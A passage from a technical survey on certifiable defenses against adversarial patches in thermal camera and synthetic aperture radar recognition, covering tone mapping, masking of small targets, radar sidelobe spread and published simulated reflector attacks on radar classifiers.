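### Fixed mappings and their cost in accuracy

A fixed mapping doesn't use frame statistics. Every pixel's output depends only on its own raw value, so an attack on one region leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and the defender can mask before or after the mapping. However, contrast can be poor. If a linear scale has to cover all 14-bit values, from 0 to 16,383, the person in the example differs from the background by only 3 levels. A narrower scale helps, but Das and colleagues object that choosing one requires knowing the environment in advance.

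Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Chameleon*, tested a fixed mapping that gets around this. They convert each raw value to a temperature T in degrees Celsius and calculate three channels, each with its own constant D:

127.5 · sin(πT / D) + 127.5.

The constants are drawn from the range 4.5 to 45. With D = 4.5, a difference of one degree can change a channel by up to 87 levels. But temperatures 9 degrees apart have the same value in that channel, so the other channels are needed to distinguish them. If the defender chooses the constants once and keeps them, nothing elsewhere in the frame can affect a pixel's three values.

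The table shows mean average precision on FLIR ADAS for three detectors, each trained on the type of input it was tested on. All the figures come from Lee and colleagues.

| Input to the detector | Depends on the rest of the frame | RetinaNet | YOLOX | Sparse R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's own equalization | yes | 25.2% | 53.5% | 37.5% |
| Stretch from lowest to highest value | yes | 22.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% |
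| Stretch with 1% cut at each end | yes | 24.1% | 49.1% | 38.4% |
| Fixed linear scale | no | 20.1% | 37.9% | 12.3% |
| Fixed sine channels | no | 29.1% | 53.3% | 41.6% |
| Full *Thermal Chameleon* network | yes | 34.7% | 56.0% | 45.7% |

Feeding the detector raw values on a fixed linear scale lowers accuracy by 5 to 25 points compared with the camera's own equalization. The sine channels lose almost no accuracy with YOLOX and improve on the camera's output with the other two detectors. Locality therefore need not reduce accuracy on clean images. The method needs a camera calibrated to measure temperature, which only some Boson+ models are. Lee and colleagues did not test it with masks or under attack.

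Learned tone mapping, in which a neural network chooses the mapping, gives higher scores. The full *Thermal Chameleon* network weights its channels using averages over the whole frame and beats the fixed sine channels by 2.7 to 5.6 points. Javidnia's *Task-Driven Neural Adaptive Gain Control* trains a network to predict a gain and an offset for every pixel. It raised YOLOX's average precision for people, at the looser standard of 50% box overlap, from 75.3% with the camera's equalization to 90.1%.

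Javidnia's comparison also includes "RAW" input, which scored only 65.1%. This score is weak evidence about fixed mappings, because the "RAW" images were stretched using each frame's own values and the detector had been trained on the camera's equalized images. The learned mapping starts from the same stretch, so a hot object can affect distant pixels in its output too.

A defender can still use either network by masking the raw frame first, because the equality holds for any step that follows the mask. Neither paper tested whether these networks keep their advantage when part of the frame is missing.

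### What can still go wrong in the raw values

Calibration marks and ghosts are already in the raw frame, so neither masking first nor using a fixed mapping removes them. A calibration mark may still fit the threat set, because it stays on the pixels where the hot object appeared. If the mark is small enough, a certificate can treat it as an ordinary patch, and the clean image is the one the camera would have delivered if the object had never been there. This does not work if the camera turned during the exposure and smeared the mark, or if the hot object is still visible elsewhere in the image, which makes two altered regions.

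A shutter addresses the cause by keeping the scene out of the correction. The camera briefly closes the shutter and recalibrates against a surface of uniform temperature. Teledyne FLIR states that this takes less than a second and by default happens at least every five minutes. Its datasheet also includes a warning that calibrating against an uneven scene without the shutter will leave that scene "burned in". Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that shutter-based correction performs poorly in moving scenes, which is why vehicle cameras often don't use it.

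A shutter alone may not be enough, because the Boson+ also runs a noise filter that learns from the scene and others that reduce noise along whole rows and columns. The datasheet doesn't specify how far from a hot object these filters can change pixels. A defender would have to measure this or switch the filters off and accept a noisier image. The camera can also change the gain of the whole sensor when at least 20% of its pixels are very hot. This feature is off by default and should stay off, because a small patch could trigger it in a scene already near the threshold.

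A ghost always adds a second affected region, and one patch can cover both regions only if the source is close to the optical center. A general two-patch certificate would cover ghosts but would be very demanding. A less demanding option is to give each mask a mirrored copy on the other side of the optical center, because the source's position determines the ghost's. This option is also derived here rather than taken from a published method. PatchCleanser would still need only 36 masks, but each would hide up to 16% of the image instead of 8%, and the two-mask check would hide up to a third. The masks would also need a margin for blur around the ghost.

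Even then, object detectors would be only partly protected, because their certificates don't limit false boxes. Mirrored masks could keep a ghost from hiding a pedestrian, but the detector might still report the ghost as a second pedestrian.

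## Masks on low-resolution thermal targets

Masking the raw frame confines an attack to the hidden region, but a certificate also requires a correct prediction from the visible pixels. In thermal surveillance images, a person may fill much less than 1% of the frame. A mask that would hide only part of a typical ImageNet object can therefore hide the whole person.

### How large the targets are

FLIR ADAS and KAIST contain street scenes filmed from a car. The FLIR camera has a 45-degree horizontal field of view, according to Strack and colleagues, so a person 1.75 meters tall should appear about 120 pixels tall at 11 meters and 40 pixels at 34 meters. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) divides KAIST pedestrians into three groups by height: above 115 pixels, 45 to 115 pixels, and below 45 pixels.

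Jia, Zhu and colleagues recorded pedestrians after dark at 26 street locations for *LLVIP* (2021). Most of the pedestrians appear at medium size, and Jia and colleagues warn that the dataset doesn't suit research on small, distant people. Their infrared camera produces images of 1280 by 720 pixels, although *Application of image-to-image translation in improving pedestrian detection* (2022) gives 1280 by 1024 for the images it used.

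The other two datasets were collected by drone. *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents DroneVehicle, which pairs color and infrared images of traffic. *HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains images of people and vehicles taken through a 25-millimeter lens. If the sensor's pixels are 17 micrometers wide, a common size, each pixel covers about 4 centimeters of the ground directly below from a height of 60 meters and 9 centimeters from 130 meters.

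| Dataset | Viewpoint | Frame in pixels | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR ADAS | car | 640 × 512 | person 120 pixels tall at 11 m, 40 at 34 m (estimate) |
| KAIST | car | 640 × 512 | pedestrians from below 45 to above 115 pixels tall |
| LLVIP | street surveillance | 1280 × 720 | mostly medium-sized pedestrians |
| DroneVehicle | drone at 80 to 120 m | 840 × 712 | vehicles from above, about 17 per image |
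| HIT-UAV | drone at 60 to 130 m | 640 × 512 | person 6 to 12 pixels across, car 51 to 110 pixels long (estimate) |

Researchers often leave out the hardest targets. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) removes KAIST pedestrians from its training images if they are under 50 pixels, cut off by the frame or heavily occluded. Strack and colleagues keep only people taller than 120 pixels.

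### One person under two patch bounds

The figures in this part follow from the masking proofs and are not published results. Suppose a person fills 16 by 40 pixels of a 640 by 512 frame, which is 640 pixels, or 0.2% of the frame. A patch covering 30% of this box measures about 14 by 14 pixels, or 0.06% of the frame. The usual ImageNet bound of 2% would allow a patch of 81 by 81 pixels in this frame, ten times the area of the person's box.

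If the defender scales the bound to the frame, every 81-pixel square must fit under at least one mask, and that mask can hide the person too. An attacker with that much space can replace the person with empty background, as with the garment discussed earlier, so no defense can guarantee recovering the person from visible evidence. *ObjectSeeker* excludes patches that cover the entire object for this reason. With the FLIR camera and the 2% bound, a person 1.75 meters tall fits inside the square at any distance beyond about 17 meters.

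Small objects already cause this problem in photographs. *ObjectSeeker* reports that 47.2% of the objects in MS-COCO cover less than 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% in PASCAL VOC, and gives small objects as one reason for its low certified recall when the patch lies over the object. The person in the example covers only 0.2% of the image.

Scaling the bound to the object is more realistic for patches that people wear, because patch and person shrink together with distance. But a small patch can still require large masks. With six mask positions per axis, PatchCleanser would need masks of 118 by 97 pixels against the 14-pixel patch, mostly to span the gaps between positions. Two such masks can hide the person almost anywhere in the frame. Masks of 20 by 20 pixels would need 6,480 positions and about 21 million pairs, and two of them could still hide nearly the whole person.

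A defender could instead cut the frame into overlapping windows slightly larger than a person and mask each window separately. In a window of 24 by 48 pixels, 27 masks of 17 by 17 pixels cover every position of the 14-pixel patch. This still takes a lot of computation. With windows every 8 pixels, one round of masking processes as many pixels as 437 full frames, for only one target size.

ObjectSeeker blanks out one side of a line at a time. In a 512-row frame, its 30 horizontal lines are 17 pixels apart, so if the attacker puts the patch across the middle of the person, the best masked image may show only a few rows of head or legs. The vertical lines hardly help, because the patch leaves only 2 of the person's 16 columns uncovered.

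| Defense against a 14-pixel patch | Rows of the person still visible in the worst case (of 40) |
|---|---|
| PatchCleanser on the full frame, 36 masks, used in pairs | usually 0 |
| 17-pixel masks in windows, used in pairs | 6 |
| 17-pixel masks in windows, used singly | 23 |
| ObjectSeeker, 30 lines per axis | 3 to 11 |
| ObjectSeeker, a line at every row | 13 |

A certified alarm is a more realistic goal than certified recovery for small thermal targets, because it needs only single masks and can rely on 23 unmasked rows of the target instead of 6. The bound on patch size must still be stated for each target size, since a person's distance from the camera isn't known in advance. A bound scaled to distant people doesn't cover larger patches on closer objects.

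### What a mask looks like in a thermal image

In a thermal image where warm things appear bright, the usual black mask fill looks like a very cold surface and a white fill like a very hot one. Real materials can look similar, and Huang and colleagues use polished aluminum for dark "cold" blocks and ceramic for bright "hot" ones.

A black mask on a warm body resembles the cold patches that attackers use to hide people. The proof still holds, because the clean and attacked images receive the same fill, but the defense can't issue a certificate if the mask makes the detector miss the person. People appear as white blocks in HIT-UAV, according to Suo and colleagues, so a detector might mistake a white mask for a person.

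Filling the mask with the average of its surroundings is less conspicuous. The average must come only from unmasked pixels, such as a one-pixel ring around the mask. If it included pixels under the mask, the patch could influence the fill and the proof would fail.

The table applies these fills to the earlier example, in which the person had a gray level of 212 and the background 127. The values are calculated, not measured.

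| Fill | Gray level | Difference from the background |
|---|---|---|
| None (the person's own level) | 212 | +85 |
| Black | 0 | −127 |
| White | 255 | +128 |
| Ring average, 14-pixel mask inside the body | 212 | +85 |
| Ring average, 17-pixel mask across the body | 165 | +38 |

Black and white mask fills both stand out from the background more than the person does. A fill that averages the ring of pixels around the mask blends in perfectly while the mask lies inside the body, but its value changes by 47 levels once the mask is three pixels wider and the ring includes background. When the mask covers the whole person, this fill makes the scene look empty.

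### Training with masks and dropping tokens

A detector can learn to ignore a fill if its training images contain it, and this can carry over to a different fill. Strack and colleagues trained one version of their detector with black patches only. On images with random-noise patches, it had an average precision of 0.81, far above the ordinary detector's and almost equal to the 0.82 of a version trained on noise patches.

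The black-only version did much worse against a digitally optimized patch, at 0.41 compared with 0.78 for the noise-trained version. This matters less for a masking certificate, which relies on images where the mask's fill has replaced the patch. The experiment did not measure how well the detectors find people under black patches, which is the number a masking defense would need.

In their main version, Strack and colleagues taught the detector to report patches. This helped greatly against the optimized patch but not against random noise, where average precision was 0.84 without this step and 0.81 with it. A defender who trains only for masks may be able to skip this step.

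Vision transformers can drop hidden tokens instead of filling in masked pixels, but each token usually covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, which is too coarse for targets this small. The following estimates are again derived rather than published. A 14-pixel mask never hides a complete square, so the method of Salman and colleagues would keep every token and set the hidden pixels to zero, which is the same as black fill. Dropping every square that the mask touches would remove up to 32 by 32 pixels and could leave only 8 of the person's 40 rows.

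Enlarging the window fourfold by repeating pixels would make each square cover 4 by 4 original pixels. The defender could then remove any 14-pixel patch by dropping at most 20 by 20 original pixels, leaving at least half of the person visible. Two such masks could still hide the whole person, so this approach also suits alarms better than recovery. Training with masks seems the best starting point for an existing detector, because it works with any network and thermal experiments support it at least indirectly.

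### Whether partial views contain enough evidence

A color photograph of a person offers many clues, such as a face, a shoe or the pattern of a shirt. Jia and colleagues observe that people in infrared images have a clear outline but no internal texture. If the outline carries most of the information, a mask that breaks it could hurt recognition more than the same mask would on a photograph.

Strack and colleagues covered part of each person with random noise, and the drop they measured supports this concern for ordinary detectors. Training recovered much of the loss. The detector that did best under noise had been trained on optimized patches, and its average precision fell only from 0.93 to 0.87. However, the test included only 154 people, all taller than 120 pixels. Half of a 48-by-120-pixel person is still 2,880 pixels, more than four times as many as the small person in the example has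 without any mask.

KAIST labels each pedestrian's occlusion as none, partial or heavy. *AMFD* (2024) points out that these labels have no quantitative definition, so a score for "heavy" occlusion can't show how many visible pixels a detector needs. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues mention a related weakness: detectors that combine color and thermal images struggle with a person in a heat-insulating jacket, even when the person is easy to recognize in the color image.

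Small thermal targets are hard to detect even without masks. Lee and colleagues tested two detectors on FLIR ADAS images processed with the camera's own equalization. RetinaNet's mean average precision was 14.7% for small objects and 58.4% for large ones, and YOLOX's was 45.8% and 71.5%. They used the standard COCO definition, under which an object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels, as the example person does.

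Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The metric averages over ten increasingly strict thresholds for overlap between the predicted and true boxes. A 16 by 40 pixel box that is off by one pixel both horizontally and vertically has only 84% overlap and fails the three strictest thresholds. With the same error, a 48 by 120 pixel box has 94% overlap and fails only one. The scores therefore overstate how hard small targets are to detect.

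The DroneVehicle results show more directly how the lack of color affects detection. Sun and colleagues describe rectangular objects that look like vehicles in infrared, and "ghost shadows" where no vehicle stands. When they added color images to their infrared detector, average precision rose by less than 1 point for cars but by about 7 points for trucks and for freight cars. Color thus helped more with telling similar vehicles apart than with finding ordinary cars.

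### The case that a few pixels are enough

In a thermal image, a person on cool ground is a bright shape with few distractions around it, so a detector may not need to see much of the shape. On HIT-UAV, YOLOv4 reached an average precision of 89.9% for people and 92.6% for cars, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable from 60 to 130 meters. Suo and colleagues argue that infrared removes irrelevant detail and makes targets easier to recognize. If people only 6 to 12 pixels across are this easy to find, the 368 pixels of the example person that a single small mask leaves visible should often be enough.

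This evidence has two weaknesses. Suo and colleagues took images from video about every two seconds and appear to have split them randomly into 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. If they split by image and not by video, the detector may have trained on nearly identical views of the same people and places it was tested on. The result also depends heavily on the network. YOLOv4-tiny, a lighter model, scored only 16.9% for people but 83.6% for cars. A mask makes every target smaller, and could make some too small for even a good detector.

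LLVIP provides some independent support. At 50% box overlap, YOLOv5 scored 96.5% on infrared images and 90.8% on the matching color images. But Jia and colleagues recorded these scenes in the dark, which disadvantages the color images, and the targets were not small.

Targets don't always have high contrast either. Suo and colleagues note that they stand out less by day, when the ground is warmer. A thermal detector then has neither texture nor strong contrast to rely on.

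A strip of body 16 pixels wide and 6 rows high may be enough to detect something warm, but it may not be enough to identify a person. It no longer has a person's upright shape, and an animal or a warm engine could produce a similar strip. A defender could certify many targets by accepting every warm fragment as a person, but the system would report people wherever it detected heat. Certified recall would not reveal this problem, because false boxes don't lower it.

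### An experiment that would decide between the two

For the test, researchers would train the same detector on matched color and thermal images, with random masks in both sets. They should use daytime scenes so that the result doesn't depend on darkness. KAIST has 1,455 daytime images in its standard test set, and DroneVehicle has 14,478 daytime pairs in total. The researchers would shrink each image so that the same target appears at several sizes, such as 120, 80, 40 and 20 pixels tall, and then hide between 0% and 100% of the target's box at every possible position.

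Each mask fill (black, white, ring average and, for transformers, dropped tokens) would need its own run. The score would be the share of targets found at the worst mask position, with the detector's threshold set to allow the same number of false boxes per image in every run. Averaging over random positions would not be enough, because a certificate must hold for the worst one.

If thermal targets have too little redundancy, detection should fall faster in thermal images than in color images as the mask grows, even for large targets. If simple outlines are enough, thermal detection should stay high until only a small number of target pixels remain, and that number should be similar for near and distant people. Scoring "any warm object" and "person" separately would show whether the detector had identified a person or only detected something warm.

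Two controls would guard against false conclusions. Training and test images should come from different places, so that the detector can't score well by memorizing backgrounds. Runs with 100% of the box hidden should produce almost no detections. If the detector still reports a person there, it is responding to the surroundings or the mask, and its scores for partly hidden people may reflect the same cues.

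## How an echo spreads across a radar image

A hot object at first changes only the part of a thermal frame that it covers, and most of the wider changes come later, from equalization. Forming a radar image spreads every echo across many pixels, and a mask could not hide all of an echo at any earlier stage. Whether a certificate can still apply depends on how far the energy spreads and how quickly it fades.

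The examples below use MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which US military researchers collected in the 1990s. Each image, or chip, measures 128 by 128 pixels and has a vehicle near its center. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives a resolution of 1 foot (0.3 meters). Its imaging settings work out at about 1.5 pixels per resolution cell, the smallest distance at which the radar can separate two objects, so neighboring pixels are about 0.2 meters apart.

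### From echoes to pixels

An echo that returns after a delay τ comes from a distance of cτ/2, where c is the speed of light. If the radar's pulses span a bandwidth B, the radar can separate objects whose distances differ by at least c/(2B). For MSTAR's bandwidth of 591 MHz, this is about 0.25 meters.

Delay can't separate two objects at the same distance, so for azimuth the radar uses the phase of the echoes. Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues (2013), in *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar*, approximate the distance between a fixed point and a radar flying past at speed v as

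r(t) ≈ r₀ + (vt)² / (2r₀).

Here r₀ is the shortest distance, which the radar reaches at time t = 0. At wavelength λ, the phase of the echo is −4πr(t)/λ. The phase therefore follows a parabola over time, called the object's phase history. The parabola's turning point shows where along the flight path the object lies.

For MSTAR, the wavelength is 3.1 centimeters and each image combines echoes from viewing angles spanning about 3 degrees. At a distance of 4,500 meters, covering those angles takes about 230 meters of flight. Over that path, the phase difference between echoes from two points 0.3 meters apart changes by one full cycle, which is roughly the change needed to distinguish them.

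To form the image, a processor compares the recorded data with the echo pattern that a single point at each position would produce. The match is strongest at the object's true position, but it does not drop to zero everywhere else. The image of a single point is called the point response, h. Because the processing is linear, the whole image is a sum of point responses:

I(x, y) = Σ aₖ · h(x − xₖ, y − yₖ).

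The complex number aₖ represents the strength and phase of the reflector at position (xₖ, yₖ). The image I is the scene's reflectivity convolved with the point response. Recognition software usually receives only the magnitude |I|.

Masking the raw data solved the equalization problem for thermal cameras, but it would make matters worse for radar. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates MSTAR's radar with 5-microsecond pulses, an estimate based on comparable systems. At that pulse length, the unprocessed echo of a small object would cover 750 meters in range and appear in every pulse along the flight path. Image formation gathers most of this energy into a few pixels, so it is much better to mask the finished image.

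### Where an object's energy lands

Potter and Moses (1997), in *Attributed scattering centers for SAR ATR*, observe that radar returns from man-made targets come mainly from isolated scattering centers, such as corners and flat plates. A vehicle therefore looks like a cluster of bright points rather than a filled outline. In the attributed scattering center model, a small center at (x, y) contributes approximately

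A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp(−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ))

at frequency f and viewing angle φ, where f_c is the radar's center frequency and j is the imaginary unit. A is the center's strength, and the exponential determines where it appears in the image. The exponent α depends on its shape, with a value of 1 for a corner made of three plates and 0 for a sphere. Larger structures, such as a cylinder or a long edge, also have a length and an orientation, and they appear as streaks several pixels long.

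A center's energy can land away from where the object stands on the ground. The radar sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a tall object is closer to an aircraft than its base is, so the top appears shifted toward the radar, an effect called layover. The object also casts a radar shadow behind it, where the pulse doesn't reach the ground and no echo returns. Making a vehicle taller therefore changes pixels at the far end of its shadow as well as on the vehicle.

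Some echoes bounce several times before they return. In a corner reflector, which consists of three plates at right angles, every triple-bounce path is as long as the direct path to the point where the plates meet, so the energy appears at that point in the image. Other bounce paths are longer, and their energy appears farther from the radar by half the extra length. Lemeire and colleagues model 15 bounce paths inside each reflector but add the reflector's image to the vehicle's, which leaves out bounces between the two.

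An object moving toward or away from the radar appears shifted in azimuth. Its speed u adds a steady slope to its phase history, which moves the turning point of the parabola. From the distance formula, the shift is r₀u/v. For an aircraft flying at 50 meters per second at a distance of 4,500 meters, an object moving at 1 meter per second appears 90 meters from its true position, far outside a chip 26 meters wide.

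The table gives examples calculated for 0.2-meter pixels and a radar looking 15 degrees below the horizontal, the angle of MSTAR's usual test images.

| Effect | Where the energy lands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct echo | at the scattering center | 1 or 2 pixels for a small reflector |
| Layover | closer to the radar | top of a 2-meter vehicle shifts by 3 pixels |
| Shadow | missing behind the object | 36 pixels long for a 2-meter vehicle |
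| Multiple bounces | at the corner, or farther from the radar | a 2-meter detour adds 5 pixels |
| Movement | to one side in azimuth | 0.1 meters per second shifts it by 45 pixels |
| Sidelobes | along the range and azimuth axes | dozens of pixels each way for a strong reflector |

The first five effects can enlarge the altered region, move it or split it in two. A defender who knows the viewing geometry could, in principle, choose a threat set that allows for them. Sidelobes are harder to deal with because they fade gradually and have no outer edge.

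### How far the sidelobes reach

A radar records a limited band of frequencies from a limited range of angles. Doerry (2007), in *Anatomy of a SAR Impulse Response*, explains that these limits cause the sidelobes and that no radar can avoid them completely. If all the data count equally, the amplitude of the response at a distance of x resolution cells along either axis is

|sin(πx)| / (πx).

The side peaks of this curve shrink roughly as 1/(πx). The first side peak is 13 decibels (dB) below the main peak. Every 20 dB is a factor of 10 in amplitude.

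The calculations from here to the end of the vote counts are derived from these formulas and the ablation proof, and are not published results. Suppose a corner reflector stands 40 dB above the clutter, the return from the surrounding ground. Its amplitude is then 100 times that of the clutter, and its sidelobes remain stronger than the clutter as long as

1/(πx) > 1/100, or x < 32.

At 1.5 pixels per cell, 32 cells are 48 pixels. The reflector may be only 0.3 meters wide, as in the simulations of Lemeire and colleagues, but its response extends almost 10 meters in each direction. (With the 0.25-meter range cells that the bandwidth gives, the reach in range would be about 40 pixels.)

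The visible response is a cross with thin arms. Away from the axes, the range and azimuth factors multiply, so sidelobes on the diagonal drop below the clutter after about three cells. Doerry notes that the azimuth arms may fork at fine resolution, with the branches separated by an angle equal to the span of viewing angles. For MSTAR this angle is about 3 degrees, so the branches are only 2 or 3 pixels apart even 48 pixels from the center.

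Radar engineers reduce sidelobes by giving less weight to data near the limits of the recorded frequencies and angles. Sandia prefers a Taylor window designed to keep all sidelobes at least 35 dB below the main peak, and Peng and colleagues list the same window for MSTAR. The window widens the main peak by 18%, which the radar can offset by collecting more data. With this window, the example reflector's sidelobes rise above the clutter for only about eight cells, or 12 pixels, on each side.

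### What the spread does to a vote count

A defender using vertical bands might make them 11 pixels wide for a 128-pixel chip, about the same proportion as 19-pixel bands in a 224-pixel photograph. The usual 2% patch is 18 pixels wide and touches 18 + 11 − 1 = 28 bands, so the correct label must lead by more than 56 of the 128 votes.

If azimuth runs horizontally, the reflector's azimuth sidelobes extend across many bands. The table counts a column as altered if it contains a sidelobe stronger than the clutter.

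| Altered region | Width in pixels | Bands touched | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed patch | 18 | 28 | more than 56 |
| Reflector with Taylor window | 25 | 35 | more than 70 |
| Widest region before certification fails | 53 | 63 | more than 126 |
| First width at which no lead is enough | 54 | 64 | more than 128 |
| Reflector without weighting | 97 | 107 | more than 214 |

At a width of 54 pixels, an attack could turn even a unanimous vote into a 64-to-64 tie. Without weighting, the reflector's echo is far wider than that. The Taylor window makes the echo narrow enough for a certificate to be possible, but a defender who planned for an 18-pixel patch and accepted vote leads just above 56 would be wrong to rely on those leads.

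Vertical bands work well against the range arm because it lies within a few columns, but horizontal bands would cross it from end to end, so switching to them doesn't help. Square masks work poorly against both arms. A mask large enough for the unweighted response would measure 97 by 97 pixels, hide 57% of the chip, and always cover the center, where the vehicle is.

A stronger reflector can also undo the benefit of weighting, because far from the main peak the Taylor window's sidelobes fade at the same rate as unweighted ones and are only about 11 dB lower. By this count, a reflector 35 dB above the clutter is enough to make certification impossible without weighting. The window raises that level to about 46 dB, only 6 dB more than in the example.

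### One bright pixel can rescale the chip

Many recognition systems divide each chip by its brightest pixel so that all values lie between 0 and 1. This breaks locality a second time, much as a thermal camera's linear stretch does. If the brightest point on a vehicle has 50 times the clutter's amplitude, it is scaled to 1. Adding the example reflector, at 100 times the clutter's amplitude, lowers that point to 0.5 and halves the values in the rest of the chip, even if a mask later covers the reflector.

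Peng and colleagues tested this effect in simulation by adding one artificial scattering center to each of 100 images and varying its maximum brightness relative to the brightest point on the target.

| Maximum brightness relative to the target's peak | Images misclassified, average over eight networks |
|---|---|
| 0 dB | 45.6% |
| 0.5 dB | 69.0% |
| 1.0 dB | 76.9% |
| 1.5 dB | 79.3% |

At 1.5 dB, scaling lowers the rest of the chip by at most about 16%, yet the error rate is 34 percentage points higher than at 0 dB. Peng and colleagues attribute the increase to suppression of the target. However, the added center also gets stronger from row to row, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase comes from scaling alone.

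The masking-first argument for thermal images also works for this step if the defender masks the radar image before dividing by the brightest visible pixel. The brightness of the visible part would vary from mask to mask, as it does with thermal images.

A fixed scale avoids that variation, as it does for thermal images, but it requires images with comparable brightness. Moreira and colleagues describe calibrating images against targets of known reflectivity, which makes their brightness comparable. MSTAR's images use an arbitrary relative scale, according to Lemeire and colleagues, so a defender would first have to choose a common reference. Calibration can also be imprecise. Doerry's example specification allows an error of 10 dB, about a factor of three in amplitude.

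### Echoes can cancel each other

A printed patch replaces the light from the surface behind it, but a radar echo adds to whatever else contributes to a pixel. The addition is coherent, so the phases matter. If a pixel has the complex value a and a new reflector contributes b, the new power is

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos Δ,

where Δ is the phase difference. Two contributions of equal strength can double the amplitude or cancel completely. Moving the reflector a quarter of a wavelength closer to the radar, about 8 millimeters for MSTAR, shifts its phase by half a cycle and can turn a bright pixel dark.

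A defender must therefore allow for a reflector darkening the pixels around it as well as brightening them. A sidelobe that falls outside the assumed patch can cancel part of the vehicle's own return. Darkening inside the patch makes no difference, because the threat set already allows those pixels to take any value.

The simulation by Peng and colleagues does not include this effect. They add the magnitude of the artificial echo to the magnitude of the original image and justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that linearity applies to the complex values, before the step that takes magnitudes. Because they add magnitudes, their added scattering centers can only brighten pixels directly, although scaling may then darken the rest of the chip.

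When an echo adds coherently to a pixel, it can change the pixel's amplitude by at most |b|, the amplitude of the added echo, regardless of phase. Weak sidelobes therefore cause only small changes, and a proof that tolerates some leakage could use this bound.

### What weighting and fixed scaling leave behind

Measurements and specifications partly support the objection that the unweighted example is unrealistic and that a well-designed system keeps an echo nearly local. Peng and colleagues found that about 50 pixels of an 88-by-88-pixel image contained 99% of the energy of one scattering center in their attacks. If those pixels formed a square, it would be only about 7 pixels wide, much smaller than the assumed patch. Doerry's figure for the sidelobe energy along one axis with a Taylor window is 27.1 dB below the rest, or about 0.2%, compared with almost 10% without weighting.

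For a masking proof, the energy left outside the mask matters more than the share the mask hides. A reflector 40 dB above the clutter has 10,000 times the power of an average clutter pixel, so even 1% of its energy equals that of at least 100 such pixels. If the reflector stands in the middle of the chip, its weighted azimuth sidelobes still have about a fifth of the clutter's amplitude at the chip's edge. Under a strict reading of the locality condition, the reflector has therefore changed every vertical band. The 70-vote lead calculated above protects the label only if changes weaker than the clutter can't alter any vote, and neither certificate proves that.

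Some evidence suggests that changes this small can matter. Peng and colleagues also tested an attack that changed each pixel by at most about 0.8 gray levels on a scale from 0 to 255. It fooled eight classifiers at rates from 2.3% to 100%, with an average of 42.4%. If the example reflector sets the top of that scale, its weighted sidelobes at the edge of the chip measure about half a gray level. This comparison overstates the danger of sidelobes because the digital attack could change each pixel independently. A reflector's position, strength and phase determine its whole sidelobe pattern, which is strong only along two axes.

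Imperfect hardware adds more leakage. Doerry shows that a regular ripple in the phase of the recorded signal creates a pair of ghost targets, one on each side of the real one. A ripple of 3 degrees that repeats seven times across the data puts the ghosts seven cells from the real target. By the usual approximation, the ghosts are about 32 dB below the main peak, which makes them stronger than any sidelobe of the Taylor window. Antenna vibration can cause such a ripple in azimuth, and at MSTAR's wavelength 3 degrees corresponds to a movement of only 0.13 millimeters.

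A very strong echo can also overload the converter that digitizes the signal. The processing is then no longer linear, so the image is no longer a sum of point responses. Doerry adds that the point response usually gets worse toward the edges of an image. The formula for an ideal window therefore gives only the best case, and a defender who wants to bound the leakage would have to measure the actual radar's response to strong reflectors at several positions.

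## Adversarial reflectors and absorbers in radar images

In simulations by Peng and colleagues, a single scattering center no brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle was often enough to fool a classifier, so an attacker doesn't need a reflector strong enough to overload the receiver. Such a center noticeably changes only a few dozen pixels. However, many attacks on radar recognition add several centers, alter a vehicle's whole surface or distort the entire image, so they may fall outside a one-patch threat set even if their sidelobes are ignored.

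### What an attacker could add to a scene

The proposed attacks use four kinds of equipment. For the passive kinds, which transmit nothing, Lemeire and colleagues list where earlier attacks placed them.

- Corner reflectors are the most common choice because they are cheap and return a bright, compact echo. Some attacks place them only around the vehicle, others both on it and around it.
- Reflecting or absorbing sheets go on the vehicle, where they make parts of its surface return more or less of the pulse.
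- Metasurfaces are engineered surfaces that can change how they reflect from one moment to the next. An attack called SAR-PeGA (2023) puts them on the vehicle, and another called MIGAA (2024) puts them around it. The technology is still developing.
- Emitted signals come from a jammer, a transmitter that sends its own signal to the radar. A jammer that imitates the delay and phase history of real echoes can in principle create false ones on the vehicle, around it or both.

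Researchers have tested these attacks only in simulation. In a version of their paper from October 2026 or later, Lemeire and colleagues write that the literature contains no validated flight test. Even so, researchers call an attack "physical" if it stays within the limits of a real object. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) calls some of these attacks "pseudo physics" because they model how objects scatter radar waves but not the actual imaging process.

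### Scattering centers tuned to one image

Peng and colleagues' 2022 method, the scattering-model-guided adversarial attack (SMGAA), uses the attributed scattering center model to calculate what an added scattering center would look like. It then uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the center's position, strength, length and orientation, so the attacker must know both the classifier and the exact image.

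The attack was tested on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly. Its average success rate was 53.7% with one center, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. The three-center images had a success rate of only 25.7% on networks other than the one under attack.

SMGAA starts its search on the vehicle and in its radar shadow, which together hold most of the information about the vehicle's shape. In a smaller test with one center, attacks that started there succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for those that started in the background. But the pulse hardly reaches the shadow, so a real reflector there would be almost invisible. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, therefore allow centers only on the vehicle. They add that the shadow moves when the radar's viewing direction changes, while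 an object fixed to the vehicle travels with it.

The on-target scatterer attack (OTSA) added one to three simulated scattering centers to 100 MSTAR images to attack nine classifiers. It succeeded more often than SMGAA, but every SMGAA center that fell outside the vehicle was discarded before successes were counted. The comparison therefore favors OTSA, which was designed to keep its centers on the vehicle.

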